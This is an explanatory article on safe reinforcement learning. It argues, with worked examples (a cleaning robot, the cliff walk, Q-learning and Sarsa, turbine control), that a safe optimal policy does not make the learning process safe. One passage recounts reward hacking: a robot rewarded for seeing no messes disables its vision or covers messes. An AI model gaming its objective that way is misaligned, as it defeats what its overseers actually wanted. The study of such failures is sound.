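# Whether a safe optimal policy guarantees a safe learning process in reinforcement learning

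## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings higher numbers, without ever being shown the right action. The method suits problems where judging behaviour is easier than prescribing it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) lists superhuman play at Go and the control of complicated robots among the method's successes. But even if a designer sets up a task so that the best way of doing it is harmless, the program can still do harm while it is learning that way by trial and error.

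A robot that learns to clean an office will serve as the running example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it in a list of research problems about accidents. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

The learning program is the agent, and the office, including its furniture and dirt, is the environment. The environment's state at each time step consists of where the robot stands, what it holds and which messes remain. The robot picks an action, such as rolling forward or lowering the mop. The environment then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward, say 1 for each mess it removes and 0 otherwise. If the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the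 field. An episode is one complete run of the task, here one evening's cleaning, after which the robot starts again from its dock.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The usual symbol is $\pi$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. To compare policies one needs a score for a whole stretch of behaviour, and the usual score is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards from time $t$ onwards:

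$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84. Discounting by itself therefore gives the cleaning robot a small reason to prefer the short way past the vase. A policy's expected return, $J_r(\pi)$, is the average return it earns from the start of an episode.

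### Why a learner explores

If the robot knew exactly how the office responds to every action, and the problem were small enough, it could compute the best policy without experimenting. Usually it does not know this. Suppose that on its first evening it rubs a coffee stain with a dry cloth, and that this works half the time. A robot that always repeats what has worked best so far may keep using the cloth and never discover that a damp mop works nine times in ten. Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they lead to.

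The simplest rule for doing this is epsilon-greedy. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks an action at random; otherwise it takes the action that looks best on current estimates. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and that whenever the robot stands beside the outlet with a wet mop, it has five actions, one of which pushes the mop in. A random draw selects that action one time in five, so the chance of an accident each time is at least $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. Over a hundred such occasions, the chance of an accident is at least $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 per cent.

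Learning does not lower this figure, because the random draw can still select the outlet even if the robot already rates it the worst option in the building. Designers commonly shrink $\varepsilon$ as training goes on, which helps later but does little for the first evenings, when the robot has learned least. Amodei and colleagues criticize both random exploration and R-max, a rule that treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise, because neither is designed to avoid danger. They also suspect that more sophisticated exploration could do greater harm, since an agent that consistently follows one bad plan may end up in more danger than one that makes isolated random moves.

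### Optimal policy, learned policy and learning process

A claim that "the robot is safe" could refer to any of these, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The optimal policy, $\pi^*$, is the policy that scores best under the designer's stated reward and constraints. Changing the learning algorithm does not change it. The cleaning task has an optimal policy (or several that tie) before anyone switches the robot on, just as a maze has a shortest path before anyone walks through it.

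The learned policy is the one that a finite training run returns, and it may fall short of the optimal policy. If training stops after fifty evenings and the robot never met a spilt drink near a computer, its behaviour in that situation is a guess. A proof that $\pi^*$ never touches the vase therefore does not guarantee that the deployed robot will avoid it.

The learning process is everything the agent does from its first action until training stops. In Murphy's description a policy has adjustable parameters, and a separate learning algorithm updates them from the observations, actions and rewards so far. Each update produces a new policy. A run of $N$ episodes, with one update after each, is thus a sequence

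$$\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots, \pi_N$$

together with the exploratory actions that the agent takes under each member. Those extra actions need a place in the notation. Under epsilon-greedy the robot does not quite follow $\pi_n$ on evening $n$. It follows a mixture,

$$b_n(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_n(a \mid s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The policy $\pi_n$ can keep well away from the outlet while $b_n$ does not, and it is $b_n$ that moves the mop.

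Some algorithms explore through their choice of policy instead of adding random actions to it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) also treats learning as a sequence of policies, one per episode. Before each episode, its algorithm OptCMDP collects all the versions of the environment that fit the data so far and plays the policy that would be best in the most favourable of them. In such cases $b_n$ and $\pi_n$ coincide, but the agent still acts on optimistic assumptions that may be false.

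### Two ways of asking for safety

A designer who wants the vase left standing can add a penalty to the reward, a negative number given whenever the vase falls. The agent still maximises a single score. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a short cut past the vase lets the robot clear one extra mess each evening, but topples the vase on one evening in ten. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of $p$ makes the short cut worth $1 - p/10$ on average, so the optimal policy avoids it only if $p$ is greater than 10. With a penalty of 5, the optimal policy takes the short cut every evening, despite the risk to the vase.

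In a real office nobody knows the one-in-ten figure beforehand, so nobody can work out the threshold. Ray and colleagues' first objection to penalties is that a designer cannot translate a desired level of safety into the right trade-off and check it before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing useful.

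The alternative is to keep harm in a separate account. A cost is a measure of harm that stands apart from the reward, for instance 1 at any step when the vase falls and 0 otherwise, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$ (discounted or not, as the designer chooses). A constraint is an upper limit $d$ on that quantity. A Markov decision process with such costs and limits is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and its optimal policy solves

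$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and its own limit. Designers can also limit the probability of an episode with a very high cost instead of the average cost.

In the vase example, let $d$ be 0.05 falls per evening. A robot that always takes the short cut has an expected cost of 0.1, so its policy is inadmissible however much extra cleaning it does. If the long way round is perfectly safe, the best admissible policy takes the short cut on half the evenings, chosen at random, for an expected cost of exactly 0.05. Efroni and colleagues point out that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random, as it is here. "Safe" means only that the policy respects the stated limit, and this robot will still break a vase about once in twenty evenings. If that is too often, $d$ needs to be lower.

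Neither penalties nor constraints, as they stand, make training safe. The robot learns from a penalty by incurring it, which here means knocking over a vase. This is Ray and colleagues' second objection to fixed penalties: they can make the optimal policy careful without requiring care throughout training. Ray and colleagues prefer constraints, but they acknowledge that the CMDP framework alone does not explain how to explore within the limit. The formula above specifies a policy but not how to learn it. In their view, constraints fix both faults of penalties if exploration satisfies the constraints too, and meeting that condition is most of the difficulty.

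Lagrangian methods, a common family of algorithms, combine the two devices. The designer sets a limit, and the algorithm enforces it with a penalty that it raises while the agent is over the limit and lowers while the agent is under it, so the designer doesn't have to guess $p$. Efroni and colleagues observe that such methods may eventually converge to the right policy but offer no guarantee for the policies they produce during learning.

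### The question, and the short answer

The question can now take an exact form. Suppose that every optimal policy of a task is safe, so that $J_c(\pi^*) \le d$ for each of them. Is the run that finds one of them safe as well? That would require

$$J_c(b_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 1, \ldots, N.$$

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, set the two requirements side by side in much this way, one constraint on the optimal policy and then the same constraint on every policy that the agent deploys while learning. They treat reward quite differently. A learner cannot be expert on its first evening, so they let performance lag and measure the lag as regret, the total shortfall against the best policy:

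$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl( J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_n) \bigr).$$

Most owners would accept the regret of a robot that cleans badly for a month and then well for ten years. Safety in this formulation, however, has to hold in all $N$ episodes, including the earliest.

A safe optimal policy does not by itself guarantee a safe learning process. The premise covers only the policies at the top of the ranking, so all the others can be arbitrarily harmful. The agent has to start with one of those others, because $\pi_1$ is chosen before there is any data, and it moves up the ranking by acting and observing the results. The safety of $\pi^*$ does not limit what the agent does in the meantime.

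In some easy cases, the run is safe anyway. If none of the robot's actions can do harm, every policy is safe and so is every run. If the robot already has a complete and correct model of the environment, it can in principle compute $\pi^*$ and follow it from the first evening. But the run is then safe because of the harmless actions or the complete model, and a safe optimum alone would not have been enough.

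The more interesting additions give the agent partial knowledge in advance. Wendl and colleagues start the agent with a cautious policy that is already safe, though it may perform the task poorly, and return control to that policy whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of further cost reaches the limit. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the constraint then holds in every episode with high probability. Another addition is a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action and replaces those it judges unsafe. In the experiments of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a standard learning algorithm without a filter accumulated violations until its policy improved enough to avoid most of them, while a valid filter kept training safe throughout.

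The importance of safety during training depends on what the agent can damage. Amodei and colleagues note that a bad exploratory move in an Atari game loses some points or a life, whereas a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Most of the successes of reinforcement learning up to 2019 came from simulators, where the agent could crash repeatedly without doing real damage. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world for tasks that are hard to simulate, especially those that involve people. Leike and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, want a robot arm to avoid hitting nearby objects or overloading its own joints during initial learning as well as in normal operation. The same concern applies to the cleaning robot if it learns in a real office. Its episodes end each evening and it starts again from the dock, but a vase it breaks in one episode stays broken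 in the next.

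## What safety means in the 2016 problem list and the surveys

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) defines an accident as a case where a designer had some task in mind and the resulting system produced harmful and unexpected results. It distinguishes three sources of accidents, according to where in the design process things went wrong.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for clearing messes has no incentive to avoid breaking the vase, which would be a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque, which is reward hacking. More training does not fix either fault, because the optimal policy is itself harmful. Amodei and colleagues write that the harm occurs "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

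Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but it cannot ask everyone in the building about every object on the floor. It has to generalise from a few checks and may do so badly. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight.

Even with a correct objective, a learner can cause harm because of what it does not yet know. One such problem is safe exploration, illustrated by the wet mop in the electrical outlet. Another is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. For example, a robot that learned on a factory floor may bring harsh cleaning materials into an office or try to wash the office pet with soap.

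This classification implies that a safe optimal policy does not guarantee safe learning, because it lists safe exploration as a problem that remains even when the designer has the right objective. The classification alone does not prove this, but the mop example shows why it is true. A designer can set the penalty for a short circuit so high that no optimal policy goes near the outlet, but a robot that knows nothing about electricity may still put the mop in it once. The list has a separate entry for distributional shift, which concerns the distance between the optimal policy and the learned policy, whereas safe exploration concerns what happens during learning.

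Amodei and colleagues want to avoid harm that outweighs the long-term value of exploring, so their standard allows some harm during learning. A robot that breaks one cheap vase on its first evening, and cleans well for ten years because of what it learned, could meet that standard but would violate a constraint of zero broken vases in every episode.

### Six routes to safer exploration

Engineers often deal with the problem by forbidding the catastrophes they can think of. A helicopter flown by a learning agent, for instance, may have a fixed routine that takes over and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could list every failure an agent running a power grid could cause. They also think that even a little knowledge helps a lot in choosing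 safely. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about them, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

The surveys describe six research approaches. Only one, using risk-sensitive criteria, changes what the agent optimises. It replaces the average return with a measure, such as the worst-case return, that gives more weight to rare disasters.

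The other five limit where or how the agent explores, and each relies on something the agent did not learn by acting in the real environment. Expert demonstrations can supply a baseline policy, and the agent then departs from it only slightly. Simulated exploration lets the agent encounter danger without doing damage, though some real exploration will probably always remain because simulators leave things out. Bounded exploration lets the agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, as when a small drone experiments high above the ground. With trusted policy oversight, the agent may try only actions from which a policy the designers already trust could recover, so a drone may dive if that policy can pull it out in time.

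The last route is human oversight, in which the agent checks risky actions with a person. The agent may need to take too many exploratory actions, or take them too quickly, for anyone to judge. It also has to recognise which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the list with real accidents and found a further weakness in human oversight. They treat test drives on public roads as a form of exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator, whose job was to intervene, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an inadequate safety culture. The case shows that human oversight can fail even when someone is assigned to intervene.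 It is limited evidence about reinforcement learning itself, since Raji and Dobbe describe a company that gathered driving data for later development, not a car that tried out manoeuvres to learn from them.

### Changing the goal and changing the exploration

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect safety constraints during the "learning and/or deployment processes". Later surveys still start from this definition. Because of the second "and/or", a method qualifies even if it protects only the finished policy or only the training, so readers cannot tell from the field's name which of the two a given method offers.

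The survey divides methods into those that change the optimisation criterion, for example to the worst-case return or to a return subject to constraints, and those that keep the criterion but change how the agent explores. Methods in the second group either give the agent outside knowledge (initial information, demonstrations or a teacher's advice) or use a measure of risk to decide how likely it is to try each action.

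García and Fernández add that the exploration branch includes the criterion branch, because changing the criterion also changes the exploration. This overlap is the best argument for a partial link between a safe optimal policy and safe learning. If the objective counts harm, an action that has once led to harm stops looking best to the agent, and an epsilon-greedy agent then takes it only when it explores at random.

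Suppose the robot beside the outlet has five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and that none of the actions earns any reward, so the robot breaks the tie at random. If the objective ignores short circuits, the robot pushes the mop into the outlet one time in five, causing about 20 accidents over a hundred occasions. If the objective penalizes short circuits, the first accident still happens, on average at the fifth occasion, because the robot has not yet learned to expect it. After that, the robot selects the outlet only in its random draws, with probability 0.02 each time, which adds about 1.9 accidents over the remaining 95 occasions. The penalty therefore reduces the total from about 20 accidents to about 3, a large improvement but still too many if one short circuit can burn the office down.

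The survey also gives the main reasons why the link is only partial. One of its criteria subtracts a multiple of the probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash or a bankruptcy, from the return. The learner estimates this probability from its own experience, so it has to reach error states repeatedly before it can avoid them. García and Fernández make the more general point that an agent without outside knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable, so it cannot completely avoid such states in a high-risk environment. Initial knowledge alone is not enough either, because the agent later explores beyond what it was told. They also note a limitation of constrained criteria, which do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

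### The notions of safety compared

"Safe" has had several meanings in this literature. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five, ranging from a dictionary definition to technical ones. One of them, that a safe agent acts and generalises in line with human desires, is closer to the problem of choosing the right objective. The technical meanings are easier to relate to an optimal policy.

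Older notions of safety concern how much the return varies. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger with two policies. The first has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst outcome of $44 + 2\gamma$, while the second has an expected return and a worst outcome of $310 + 2\gamma$. An agent that maximises the average chooses the first policy, accepting a much lower worst outcome for one extra point of expected return, while an agent that maximises the worst case chooses the second. The worst-case rule can be too cautious, however, because it gives full weight to events that may never occur. In a test beside a simulated cliff, the pessimism of a learner that followed this rule did more harm than good.

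Low variance is a poor proxy for safety for a different reason. A robot that breaks exactly one vase every evening has zero variance in its nightly breakages. Variance also penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes as much as unexpectedly bad ones, and it can understate rare disasters.

Another notion marks certain states or transitions as unsafe and requires the agent to avoid them. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues developed it in their 2008 paper *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* with gas turbines in mind. At high output, a turbine's combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the machine. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from it. A safe controller must therefore avoid supercritical states too, even if no fatal transition has occurred yet.

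Their simulated turbine shows how little the current reward may reveal. The fuel level $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. The humming $h$ and the reward $r$ follow

$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\; \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right), \qquad r_t = 4f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2,$$

and a reward below $-1$ is fatal. Suppose a learner starts at $f = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$ and adds fuel at every step, since fuel raises the reward. At $f = 0.85$ it can still save the turbine by cutting back. One step later, at $f = 0.9$, the humming is only about 1.8 and the reward is 3.1, well over twice what the best policy averages in the long run. But it is now too late. Even if the learner cuts the fuel at every step from there, the humming passes 10 within four steps and the reward drops to about $-2$.

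Hans and colleagues remark that an optimal policy is not necessarily safe. They also regard epsilon-greedy exploration as unsafe, and add that fatal transitions are particularly hard to avoid if the optimal policy is itself unsafe. A safe optimal policy therefore helps, but they require more for exploration without fatal transitions. A safe policy must exist, the agent must start in a safe state, and it needs both an estimate of each action's safety and a backup policy that leads back to safe states. With these in place, the agent explored much of the simulated turbine's range in both experiments without a fatal transition. Most of the policies they then computed from the data came within a fraction of a per cent of the best possible reward. The simulation was an easy case, with only two variables and no randomness.

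Under another definition, an agent is safe if it visits only states from which it can return to where it started, at least with some chosen probability. García and Fernández point out that many risky tasks by nature lack this possibility of return. For example, a helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash.

Limits on expected cost are now the most common notion of safety, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), and Ray and colleagues proposed them as the standard formalism. But limiting the average cost does not suit some harms. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. One drop is a failure, however carefully the robot behaves at other times. Zhao and colleagues therefore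 study limits that the agent must respect at every state it visits.

Total limits and step-by-step limits are more closely related than they look. Suppose the robot may bump into furniture at most three times in an evening. This is the same as requiring, at each step, that the cost of that step should not exceed what is left of the allowance. Ignoring discounting, if $\xi$ is the allowance and $c_h$ the cost at step $h$ of an episode that ends at step $H$, then

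$$\sum_{h=0}^{H} c_h \le \xi \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad c_h \le \xi - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} c_k \;\text{ for every step } h.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this identity to show that a limit on the total is a special case of a step-by-step limit that may change over time.

The table shows whether an optimal policy that is safe in the usual sense, with an expected cost of at most $d$, is also safe in the other senses.

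| Notion of safety | What a policy must do | Does an optimal policy with $J_c(\pi^*) \le d$ satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance of return | Earn much the same return in every episode | Not necessarily: a limit on average cost does not restrict the spread of returns |
| Worst-case return | Make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be | Not necessarily: a robot that breaks a vase on one evening in twenty still has its bad evenings |
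| No unsafe states | Never enter a state marked as unsafe, or one from which harm is unavoidable | Only if the cost counts every such entry and $d = 0$ |
| Ability to return | Stay where it can get back to its starting state | Not necessarily: the best way to do the task may end somewhere with no way back |
| Limit on expected cost | Keep the average cost per episode at or below $d$ | Yes, by definition |
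| Limit at every state | Keep the cost of each single step under a fixed limit | Not in general, though $d = 0$ is enough if both limits use the same cost |

A designer can write any of these notions into the problem, and the optimal policy will then satisfy it if any policy can. This does not guarantee a safe learning process, because every row describes a single policy. Even the strictest formulation that Wachi and colleagues list, which requires the cost to stay under the limit at every step with probability 1, covers only the steps of an episode under one policy $\pi$. The earlier policies in a training run therefore need a separate requirement.

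### Safe after convergence or safe during training

Zhao and colleagues divide their survey mainly by whether methods meet that extra requirement. "Safety after convergence" means the final policy respects the limits but earlier policies may break them, while "safety during training" means the earlier policies respect them too.

Zhao and colleagues see a use for both methods that aim at safety after convergence and methods that aim at safety during training. The former need fewer assumptions, work on more complicated machines and can explore unsafe states, which often leads to a higher final reward. Zhao and colleagues recommend them where early mistakes are unlikely to do harm. The latter explore more cautiously and usually need substantial prior knowledge, such as the machine's equations of motion, an accurate simulator or a set of earlier recordings.

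Wachi and colleagues mark each algorithm in their survey according to whether its safety guarantee applies during training, after convergence or both. Among the algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE has a guarantee during training. Among those with a fixed limit on every step, seven of eight have one. A likely explanation for the difference is that researchers who need safe training, for planetary exploration or medical treatment, have tended to choose step-by-step limits. The choice of limit does not by itself produce the guarantee, for the reason given above. Wachi and colleagues also point to offline learning, in which an algorithm works out a policy from a fixed set of old data. Its training is safe because the agent does not act.

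Such tables are good evidence of how researchers use the word "safe" and of where guarantees are missing. They are much weaker evidence that a particular method works, since the marks show what is guaranteed under a theorem's own assumptions. The marks also differ between surveys. RL-CBF corrects the agent's proposed actions with a tool from control theory that keeps a system inside a safe region. Wachi and colleagues list it as safe during and after training, while Zhao and colleagues file it under safety after convergence. Recovery RL hands control to a backup policy when it predicts danger. Zhao and colleagues list it under safety during training, although they write that violations are inevitable with it, while Wachi and colleagues credit it with no guarantee in either phase. Summaries of older work can also be inaccurate. Gu and colleagues attribute to Hans and colleagues a scheme in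 which people label the states, but the original paper derives its categories from a threshold on the reward.

Recent definitions are firmer than the one from 2015. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the goal as satisfying constraints "during training and deployment", without the "or" of the 2015 definition. Their formal problem is narrower, because it is only to find the best policy among those that meet the cost limits and leaves out the training run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules out a robot that learns fast by crashing repeatedly, and argues that safety is more than another term in the reward, partly because a violation may be unacceptable in training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) broadens the idea of exploration. If the agent is unsure how its surroundings respond, every action has an uncertain outcome and is therefore to some degree exploratory,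 including the actions the agent believes are best.

Safe training does not guarantee safe deployment either. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which concerns industrial processes, criticises well-known safe-learning methods for addressing safety in training but taking deployment for granted. An operator must still make a single decision about whether to trust the trained controller under working conditions or keep a conventional one.

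Researchers have been slower to change what they measure. Helicopter control was one of the tasks in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. The winning entry reduced crashes by starting from copies of error-free teacher policies, but the organisers scored only performance after the learning phase. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies still compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy, even though Ray and colleagues had proposed averaging the cost over all of training. Comparing only final policies can hide violations during training. On one simulated humanoid task in *CRAX* (2026), every method met the cost limit at the end, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

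## Small examples in which a safe optimum needs unsafe learning

Training can cause harm that the optimal policy never causes, even in a task with one state and two actions. Suppose that in each episode the cleaning robot chooses once between a safe action, which earns 1, and a harmful action, which earns −100. The optimal policy always takes the safe action. If each harmful choice has a cost of 1, then $J_c(\pi^*) = 0$, so this policy meets even the strictest possible limit, $d = 0$.

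Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ searches for that policy. It estimates each action's reward, starting both estimates at 0 and breaking ties at random. If it takes the safe action first, its estimates become 1 for the safe action and 0 for the harmful one. If it takes the harmful action first, they become 0 for the safe action and −100 for the harmful one. Either way, the learner has found the right policy after one episode, and the safe action keeps the higher estimate for the rest of the run.

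The learner continues to cause harm because it picks at random in a tenth of the episodes, and half of those picks are the harmful action. It therefore causes harm in 5 per cent of episodes, or about 50 in a run of 1,000. The chance of no harm in such a run is $0.95^{1000}$, less than one in $10^{22}$. The learned policy earns 1 per episode, but the learner averages $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 100 = -4.05$.

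Raising the penalty from 100 to a million does not help. The learner still takes the harmful action about 50 times, because the random draw does not depend on the estimates, and its average reward falls to about −50,000. Once the safe action looks best, a larger penalty does not change what the learner does. The penalty helped in the mop and outlet example only because the robot had no other reason to prefer one action to another.

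Exploring less as time goes on does help. Let $\varepsilon = 1/t$ in episode $t$. The chance of harm in that episode is then $1/(2t)$, and the expected number of harmful choices in $N$ episodes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2t} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln N + 0.577\right).$$

This comes to about 4 in the first 1,000 episodes, 7 in the first million and 11 in the first billion. The total harm grows without limit, even though harm becomes steadily rarer.

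A designer can keep the expected total number of harmful choices finite by shrinking exploration faster. With $\varepsilon = 1/t^2$, that total stays below 0.83 however long the run lasts, and in about 36 per cent of runs the learner never takes the harmful action. This is desirable when the action's reward is −100. If the reward were 10 instead, the learner would behave the same way until it first tried the action, so about 36 per cent of runs would never discover that it was better.

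### What the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires

Q-learning is a standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy without a model of the environment. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it stores a number $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new value:

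$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right].$$

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that these estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards, a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and fractions $\alpha$ that shrink at a suitable rate. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely many times, which they call the most important condition. They add that when rewards and transitions are random, no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker condition.

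A single trial isn't enough because it may mislead. The damp mop removes a coffee stain nine times in ten, but one robot in a thousand will see it fail on its first three tries. If that robot then gives up on the mop, it will use the less effective dry cloth forever. Any fixed number of trials leaves some chance of such a mistake, and only an unlimited number reduces it to zero. This requirement also applies to harmful actions, so a learner that meets it through its own actions will repeatedly take every harmful action available to it.

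The schedule $\varepsilon = 1/t$ is close to the least exploration that satisfies the condition. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) study schedules of the form $c/n$, where $n$ counts the visits to a state and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. They prove that if the probabilities of taking an action on successive visits add up to infinity, the learner takes it infinitely often. The $c/n$ schedules qualify because the sum of $1/n$ is infinite, but a $1/n^2$ schedule would not, because its sum is finite. Under the $c/n$ schedules, exploration also fades, and the learner's behaviour itself converges to an optimal policy.

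Singh and colleagues offer this as a start on how to earn high reward both asymptotically and during learning. It is a reasonable start for reward, but a safety limit that applies to every episode is harder to meet. In the two-action task with $\varepsilon = 1/t$, the learner's policy breaks a limit of $d = 0.01$ harmful choices per episode in each of the first 49 episodes and meets it from the fiftieth onwards. It breaks a limit of zero in every episode.

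The theorem rules out a guarantee of optimality across every task of a certain kind for a learner that has only its own experience and avoids some actions. A particular learner may still succeed with much less exploration. Singh and colleagues list impressive programs that always took the action that looked best, including the strongest backgammon program of the time and an elevator controller. The theorem also does not specify where the trials come from. Watkins and Dayan note that one trial need not begin where the last one ended, so a faithful simulator or a set of old records could in principle supply the dangerous ones.

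### The cliff walk

In the two-action task, the learner's random choices do not affect which policy it learns. The cliff walk, a well-known textbook example, shows that they can when actions have later consequences. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid 4 cells high and 12 wide. It starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step earns −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted.

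The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps and earns −13. Moves on this grid always succeed, so an agent that follows the optimal policy never falls.

An agent that follows it with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ falls often. At the start and in each of the ten cells above the cliff, one of the four actions leads over the edge. A random draw selects that action with probability $0.1/4 = 0.025$, so the chance of a fall on the way, ignoring detours, is

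$$1 - 0.975^{11} \approx 0.24.$$

Q-learning's update assumes that the agent will take the best next action, $\max_b Q(s',b)$, and so ignores the random moves it will make during training. It correctly learns that the path along the edge is optimal, but random moves keep sending the agent over the edge as it follows that path. Its average return during training settles at around −50 per episode, compared with the −13 that the learned policy would earn without random moves. Even a penalty of a million for falling would not change the learned route, because an agent that follows it without random moves never falls.

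Sarsa is an algorithm that differs from Q-learning in one term. It replaces the best next action with $a'$, the action that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right].$$

Occasionally $a'$ is a random step over the edge, which lowers Sarsa's estimates for the cells near the cliff. An agent walking along the edge loses at least $0.025 \times 100 = 2.5$ points on average in each of the ten cells above the cliff, or 25 points in total. A route along the top row takes 17 steps, only four more than the shortest. Sarsa therefore learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, and its return during training settles at around −25, which is higher than that of the learner with the shorter route.

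Singh and colleagues give an even smaller case, with three states, in which the best action depends on how much the agent explores. One action leads to a place where a wrong move carries a large penalty. If the agent never explores, that action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, the alternative is better, at 58.8 against 58.6.

Singh and colleagues also prove that if exploration continues forever at a fixed rate, Sarsa converges to the best policy among those that include the required random moves. If exploration fades out slowly enough, Sarsa converges to the ordinary optimal policy. On the cliff walk, the agent then moves back to the edge as its random moves become rare and the edge becomes less dangerous. They regard permanent exploration as somewhat self-contradictory, because convergence also requires the learning rate to shrink to zero, so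 the agent ends up exploring without learning anything from it.

Sarsa's longer route offers only limited safety. The starting cell is next to the cliff, so even a perfect version of the route begins with a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall. Sarsa also learns to avoid the edge only by falling over it during training.

### Two worlds that look alike

Both examples use a learner that explores crudely. A cleverer one would stop taking an action once it had clearly proved harmful, which in the two-action task could be after a single try. A general argument covers whether any learner could avoid even that first try.

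Suppose the robot already has a safe way of cleaning and finds an unlabelled switch on the office wall. In one possible office, the switch starts an extractor fan that makes cleaning twice as fast. In another, it sets off the sprinklers and ruins the computers. The optimal policy is safe in both offices, since it uses the switch only in the first.

Until the robot presses the switch, it observes the same things in both offices. Its chance of pressing the switch can depend only on what it has observed, so the probability $p$ that it ever does so is the same in both. The robot does serious harm with probability $p$ in the office with the sprinklers, and fails to find the optimal policy with probability at least $1-p$ in the office with the fan. These probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

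A learner with $p = 0$ is safe in both offices but cleans at half speed forever in the one with the fan. A learner with $p = 1$ can become optimal in the office with the fan but is certain to flood the one with the sprinklers. Setting $p = 0.01$ reduces the chance of a flood to 1%, but the learner then misses the fan 99% of the time. Better reasoning does not help, because the robot has no evidence to reason from.

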